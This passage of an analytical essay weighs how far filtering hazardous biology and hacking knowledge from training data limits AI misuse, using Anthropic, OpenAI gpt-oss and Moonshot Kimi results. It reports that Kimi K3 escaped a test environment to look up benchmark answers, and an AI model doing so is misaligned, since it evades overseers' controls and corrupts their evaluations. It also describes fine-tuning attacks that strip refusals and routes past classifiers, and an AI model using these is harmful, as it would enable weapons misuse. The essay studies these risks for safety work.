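Outsiders can't check any of this, because Wei gave no scores, model sizes or description of the filters. Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied by asking whether Anthropic used a simple list of terms or a filter with several stages, whether it tested the models with exam questions or with longer tasks designed by experts, and how much neighbouring knowledge was lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. He also asked whether the company had run all these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones. That question is fair because Wei's points about tools and the drawbacks of better filtering are at least partly predictions.

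O'Brien's team found that most of the loss in harmless knowledge went away when they replaced the removed documents with extra text on general biology. If Anthropic left that step out, some of the harm to science that Wei describes may be avoidable. But O'Brien's evidence comes from school and college exam questions, and Wei was worried about models that help with research. Extra textbook material can't replace research papers close to the removed subject, and neither side seems to have published a research-level test.

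The experiment Anthropic published in August 2025 may have found much the same effect as Wei describes. Anthropic reported a 33% reduction in harmful capability, which sounds more favourable than Wei's account, but this was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points in accuracy.

The company's safety policy may also explain why it found such an effect too small to be worthwhile. Under its 2025 rules, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), unless it could establish that a model was far enough below the threshold for helping with weapons. It released Claude Opus 4 with those protections in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). Under such a rule, a filter that removes a third of the ability doesn't change the required protections unless it takes the model clearly below the threshold,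 so the company has to build the classifiers as well as the filter. A developer with no classifiers to fall back on would value the same reduction much more.

Anthropic's descriptions of its training data don't make clear whether the company filtered out knowledge about weapons. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, without naming any subject they target. It uses nearly the same words for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from 2026. Deduplication only removes repeated documents, and a classifier could be used to detect anything from spam to virology.

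### What OpenAI tested and what it left out

OpenAI has been more specific about gpt-oss, its open-weight model from August 2025. According to the model card, which Goldman quotes, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o. It had therefore also filtered the data for GPT-4o, a hosted model whose use it could monitor.

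The company's study of worst-case fine-tuning is the most detailed work any large developer has published on this subject. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and GPU time worth millions of dollars, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Further training easily reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero and left the model's score on a hard science test intact. The non-profit SecureBio then helped test the versions trained for biology. On average, these did about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, with browsing.

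The attack did not train the model on the documents the filter had removed, which would have tested the filter. Wallace and colleagues list this omission among the study's limitations. The computing for this extra training would probably have been a small part of the budget. Good documents are scarce, but OpenAI presumably already had them, since its own filter had picked them out. The study estimates what an attacker could do without training the model on the removed material, so it may underestimate the worst case.

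It did test a milder measure, halving several biology datasets, which left gpt-oss no worse at biology than o4-mini. Halving is a weak intervention because a model that would have read fifty articles about Oda Lindqvist, the invented mapmaker, still reads twenty-five and can still learn where she was born. Wallace and colleagues point out that the result might also be mildly reassuring, because if removing half the data made so little difference, restoring it might not help an attacker much. The result is not evidence either way about the documents that the filter removed completely.

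OpenAI based its case for releasing gpt-oss on a comparison with other open-weight models, not on the filter. One of those models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The team had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so their worst-case capabilities were probably higher than their scores. But the researchers point out that if each release is compared only with the last, a series of small increases in capability could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

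Because the weights of gpt-oss are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the fine-tuning. But outsiders have neither the filter nor an unfiltered version of the model for comparison.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of a late filter

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published something rarer, a comparison of a very large model with and without the removal of hacking knowledge. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and gives 4 November as the latest date for releasing the weights.

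Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises how it came about. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its training went on. The company traced this to two sources: security material in the text used midway through training, and security tasks among the exercises for reinforcement learning. It took both out and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. These are Moonshot's own figures, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports them:

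| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (the released version) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks K3 failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved far more than its predecessor. The extra training raised K3's score by 57 points with the security data and by 48 points without it, so about five sixths of the improvement came from something other than that data.

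The filter may have missed a lot, or the model may have learned the skill from ordinary programming. Exploiting a flaw involves reading code closely, guessing what will happen, testing the guess and correcting it, and a model practises all of these when it fixes harmless bugs. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites Cooper and others (2024) and Barez and others (2025) for the view that capabilities are hard to define, hard to remove without side effects, and hard to trace to particular training data. Developers can't tell what to filter if they don't know which documents produce an ability, whereas a single fact, such as a person's birthplace, is much easier to target.

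Moonshot also applied its filter only in the middle and final stages of training, after the model had already learned from its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that a filter loses much of its effect when it is applied this late.

An 81% score may understate what the released model can do for a user who keeps trying. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released version would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the other version on about 54%. With five attempts instead of three, the released version would solve 94% of the tasks. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but they would still make up part of the difference between the two versions.

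Moonshot set itself the modest goal of not releasing open weights that push hacking ability beyond what the most capable existing models can already do, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. By the company's own numbers, which nobody outside it has verified, the filter moved K3.1 Pro's hacking ability from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. Independent groups can test the released version once the weights come out, but checking the comparison also requires the 90.5% version and the in-house test.

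None of the reported figures show how long the reduction would last through fine-tuning. Moonshot's unfiltered version shows what the same model can do if its training includes security tasks, and public hacking competitions provide plenty of practice problems. But when OpenAI's team trained gpt-oss on such problems, the model improved very little, so recovery isn't certain.

K3 may have scored low because its training data was accidentally filtered. US officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about hacking. The Decoder suggests that text gathered this way would have contained little about hacking, which might explain why K3 was weak at it but strong at other things. This explanation is speculative and depends on the accusation being true. If it is right, the gap in K3's knowledge lasted for only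 one version, and Moonshot closed most of it without adding the missing material.

### The argument that filtering is redundant

Readers of Wei's post generalized his remark about tools into the following argument. It assumes the filter works perfectly, leaving no trace of the dangerous knowledge in the weights, removing no harmless knowledge, and preventing recovery through fine-tuning.

1. The model can still reach the knowledge by searching for it or by reasoning.
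2. The developer therefore needs a safeguard that stops dangerous use of knowledge wherever it comes from, such as classifiers or a model that reliably declines to help.
3. That safeguard also stops dangerous use of knowledge stored in the weights.
4. So filtering adds little.

The claim about search is fairly strong, because a filter removes web pages from the training data but not from the web, so a search can still find most of them. Some pages will have since disappeared, and reading a few pages doesn't make a model as familiar with a field as training on thousands does. The open-book test showed that filtered models can read about a removed subject, but nobody seems to have tested how well they research one on their own.

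In the autumn of 2026, O'Brien called his team's footnote, which said that people could just as well search for themselves, a mistake that came from thinking about the chatbots of 2025. He wrote that he knows how to program but still gets enormous help from the agents that now run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an agent could help someone who has the documents but lacks the time or skill to use them.

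The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion, which requires a safeguard that hardly ever fails. If classifiers stop 99% of 10,000 dangerous requests, 100 still get through. An unfiltered model would answer all 100, while a filtered one would first have to find the knowledge or work it out. If it succeeds in 60 cases, the filter has prevented 40 dangerous answers. If it succeeds in 98, the filter has prevented two. The argument holds only in the second case, and nobody has published a figure that shows which case is closer to reality. People who get past a classifier are probably the most persistent and may well supply the missing text themselves, which would favour the argument.

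A model that has to search for hazardous information is also easier to monitor. The company can check its queries and the pages it downloads before it goes any further, whereas a fact recalled from the weights first appears in the model's reasoning or answer.

Classifiers have another gap, which Wybitul calls the dual-use dilemma. A locksmith and a burglar may ask the same question about how a certain lock works. A classifier that processes only the text will block some locksmiths, let some burglars through, or both. Filtering doesn't solve this, since it withholds the knowledge from everyone.

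O'Brien's answer is for a company to make two models. It would train one on filtered data and offer it to the general public. It would then train a copy further on the removed text and offer that version only to registered users, such as biologists. He guesses that the general model would be enough for more than 99% of users. The plan depends on filtered models being able to relearn a subject from enough text, which is also their main weakness against attackers.

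Wybitul also considers separate models. He likes that they are robust, since no prompt can extract knowledge a model doesn't have, but he thinks a company would have to maintain dozens of them, one for each combination of permissions. O'Brien's two models would be easier to manage, but every registered user would get access to everything that was removed.

Requiring proof of identity or training for every question about disease-causing organisms might cause little inconvenience. Wybitul estimates that it would affect 0.85% of queries, compared with the about 0.5% that Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refuse. Identity checks cost less than two dollars per person, but tying names to questions creates privacy risks, and researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access.

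He also sketches a single model with a removable part for each sensitive subject, using a version of gradient routing. The company would check a user's permissions whenever one of these parts became active. An attacker who kept a part inactive to avoid the check would lose access to the knowledge stored in it. Nobody has built this, and it would fail if some of the knowledge were stored elsewhere in the network.

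All of these proposals assume that filtering has only minor drawbacks. O'Brien's filter needed very little extra computation, so even a small benefit could justify it. But if Wei is right that an effective filter also removes a lot of useful science, the small benefit isn't worth that loss for a model that already has good classifiers.

### Whether models could rediscover what people discovered

The broadest version of the claim about reasoning is that a sufficiently capable model could work out any dangerous technology again, because people worked out each one in the first place. On this view, no filter can prevent this unless it also removes the surrounding science or the model's ability to reason.

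This is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible in principle, but it leaves out how much work the rediscovery would take. People made most of these discoveries through years of experiments, with many failures, and a model that only has text can't repeat the experiments by thinking. It would need a laboratory, or a person willing to carry out its instructions and report back. The attacker would have to run a research project to get an answer that an unfiltered model might have given in a minute. Forcing attackers to do this extra work is most of what a filter's supporters hope for.

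But rediscovering the knowledge is probably easier for a model than the original discovery was for people. The model starts with modern knowledge of the neighbouring fields, which the original discoverers lacked. It may also know that a solution exists and roughly what the solution achieves, as the models in the algorithm study did. And it can make many attempts at once.

Whether a model can re-derive removed knowledge depends mostly on how much time and material each failed attempt uses. Moonshot's figures suggest that the claim is already fairly convincing for software exploits, because a computer can test each attempt quickly. The claim is much weaker for biology and chemistry, where many steps require materials and waiting.

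More capable models will need fewer trials, so the dispute is largely about how long removal will keep working. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then stop working as models improve, but how long that will take is unknown. He has said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to measure how the effect of filtering changes with model size but lacked the computing power. Early in 2026, he hoped they could start in the second half of the year.

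### Hosted models, search agents and open weights

How much a developer gains by removing hazardous knowledge from a model depends on which ways of recovering it remain, and these differ considerably between kinds of release.

| | Hosted model without search | Hosted agent with search | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by users | Only if the company offers it | Only if the company offers it | Always possible |
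| Text pasted into the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search | No | Yes, with the company's tools | Yes, with any tools |
| Reasoning | Within the company's limits | Within the company's limits, helped by tools | As long as the user will pay for |
| Company can check requests and answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company can correct or withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | No |

Removal is most useful in a hosted model without search. The company can block hazardous requests with classifiers, and removal is a backup for when those fail, because most people who get past them can get only what the model learned in training. Even unlearning that merely hides knowledge helps here, since the attacks that undo it most easily require access to the weights. Outsiders don't have that access unless the company lets customers fine-tune the model, in which case ten harmless examples might be enough to restore the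 knowledge.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use it like an open-weight model, without the classifiers, so the hazardous knowledge is missing only if the developer succeeded in keeping it out. Wei counts this protection after theft among the advantages of filtering. The ASL-3 protections include better security against theft for the same reason, so a company has to decide whether money for a filter would do more good if spent on security.

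The redundancy argument best fits a hosted agent with search. The agent can fetch most of what the filter removed, and the company has to monitor the agent whether or not it filters. The company also controls the search tool, so it can block sites and log queries. But it can't assume that an agent will stay within those limits. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up benchmark answers online. The benefit of filtering is probably small for this kind of agent, but nobody has measured it.

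The redundancy argument fails for open-weight models because it relies on a safeguard that users can remove. This was one of O'Brien's main replies to Wei. Classifiers run on the company's computers, so a user with a copy of the weights can run the model without them. A little fine-tuning removes refusal training. A developer who wants any protection to remain after release has to build it into the weights, and filtering is the best-tested way to do this.

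Removal also has to withstand the most in models whose weights are openly released. An attacker can fine-tune the model and also put the missing text in the prompt, and no combination of defences that O'Brien's team tried withstood both. There is also no time limit, so someone who downloads a model in 2026 can connect it to the search tools of 2029, or have a more capable model collect and organise training text that was previously too expensive to assemble. The developer can't apply a better filter to copies that people have already downloaded. The Decoder quotes a description of open models' growing hacking abilities as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

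How much one developer's filter achieves also depends on what other developers release. An attacker doesn't have to restore what Moonshot removed if DeepSeek's model is just as good at the task and easier to get. Filtering an open model therefore helps most while that model is ahead of the rest, and the benefit ends when someone releases an equally capable model without a filter.

By the autumn of 2026 O'Brien was worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and that his own paper had presented it too favourably. When a commenter replied that companies which use filtering as marketing tend to release poor models anyway, he cited Moonshot, whose model he thought too capable to dismiss. Its filtering results looked weak to him, yet the headline was that filtering had curbed the model's hacking ability. In his view, a robust safeguard for open weights would stop a model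 from learning the dangerous subject later and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. He doesn't think anyone knows how to build that yet, and he wants developers of open models to start paying for the research now. A year earlier, Wallace and colleagues had called for similar work and for spending on society's defences against biological and cyber attacks, because they thought even small open models might eventually reach the level OpenAI classes as high risk.
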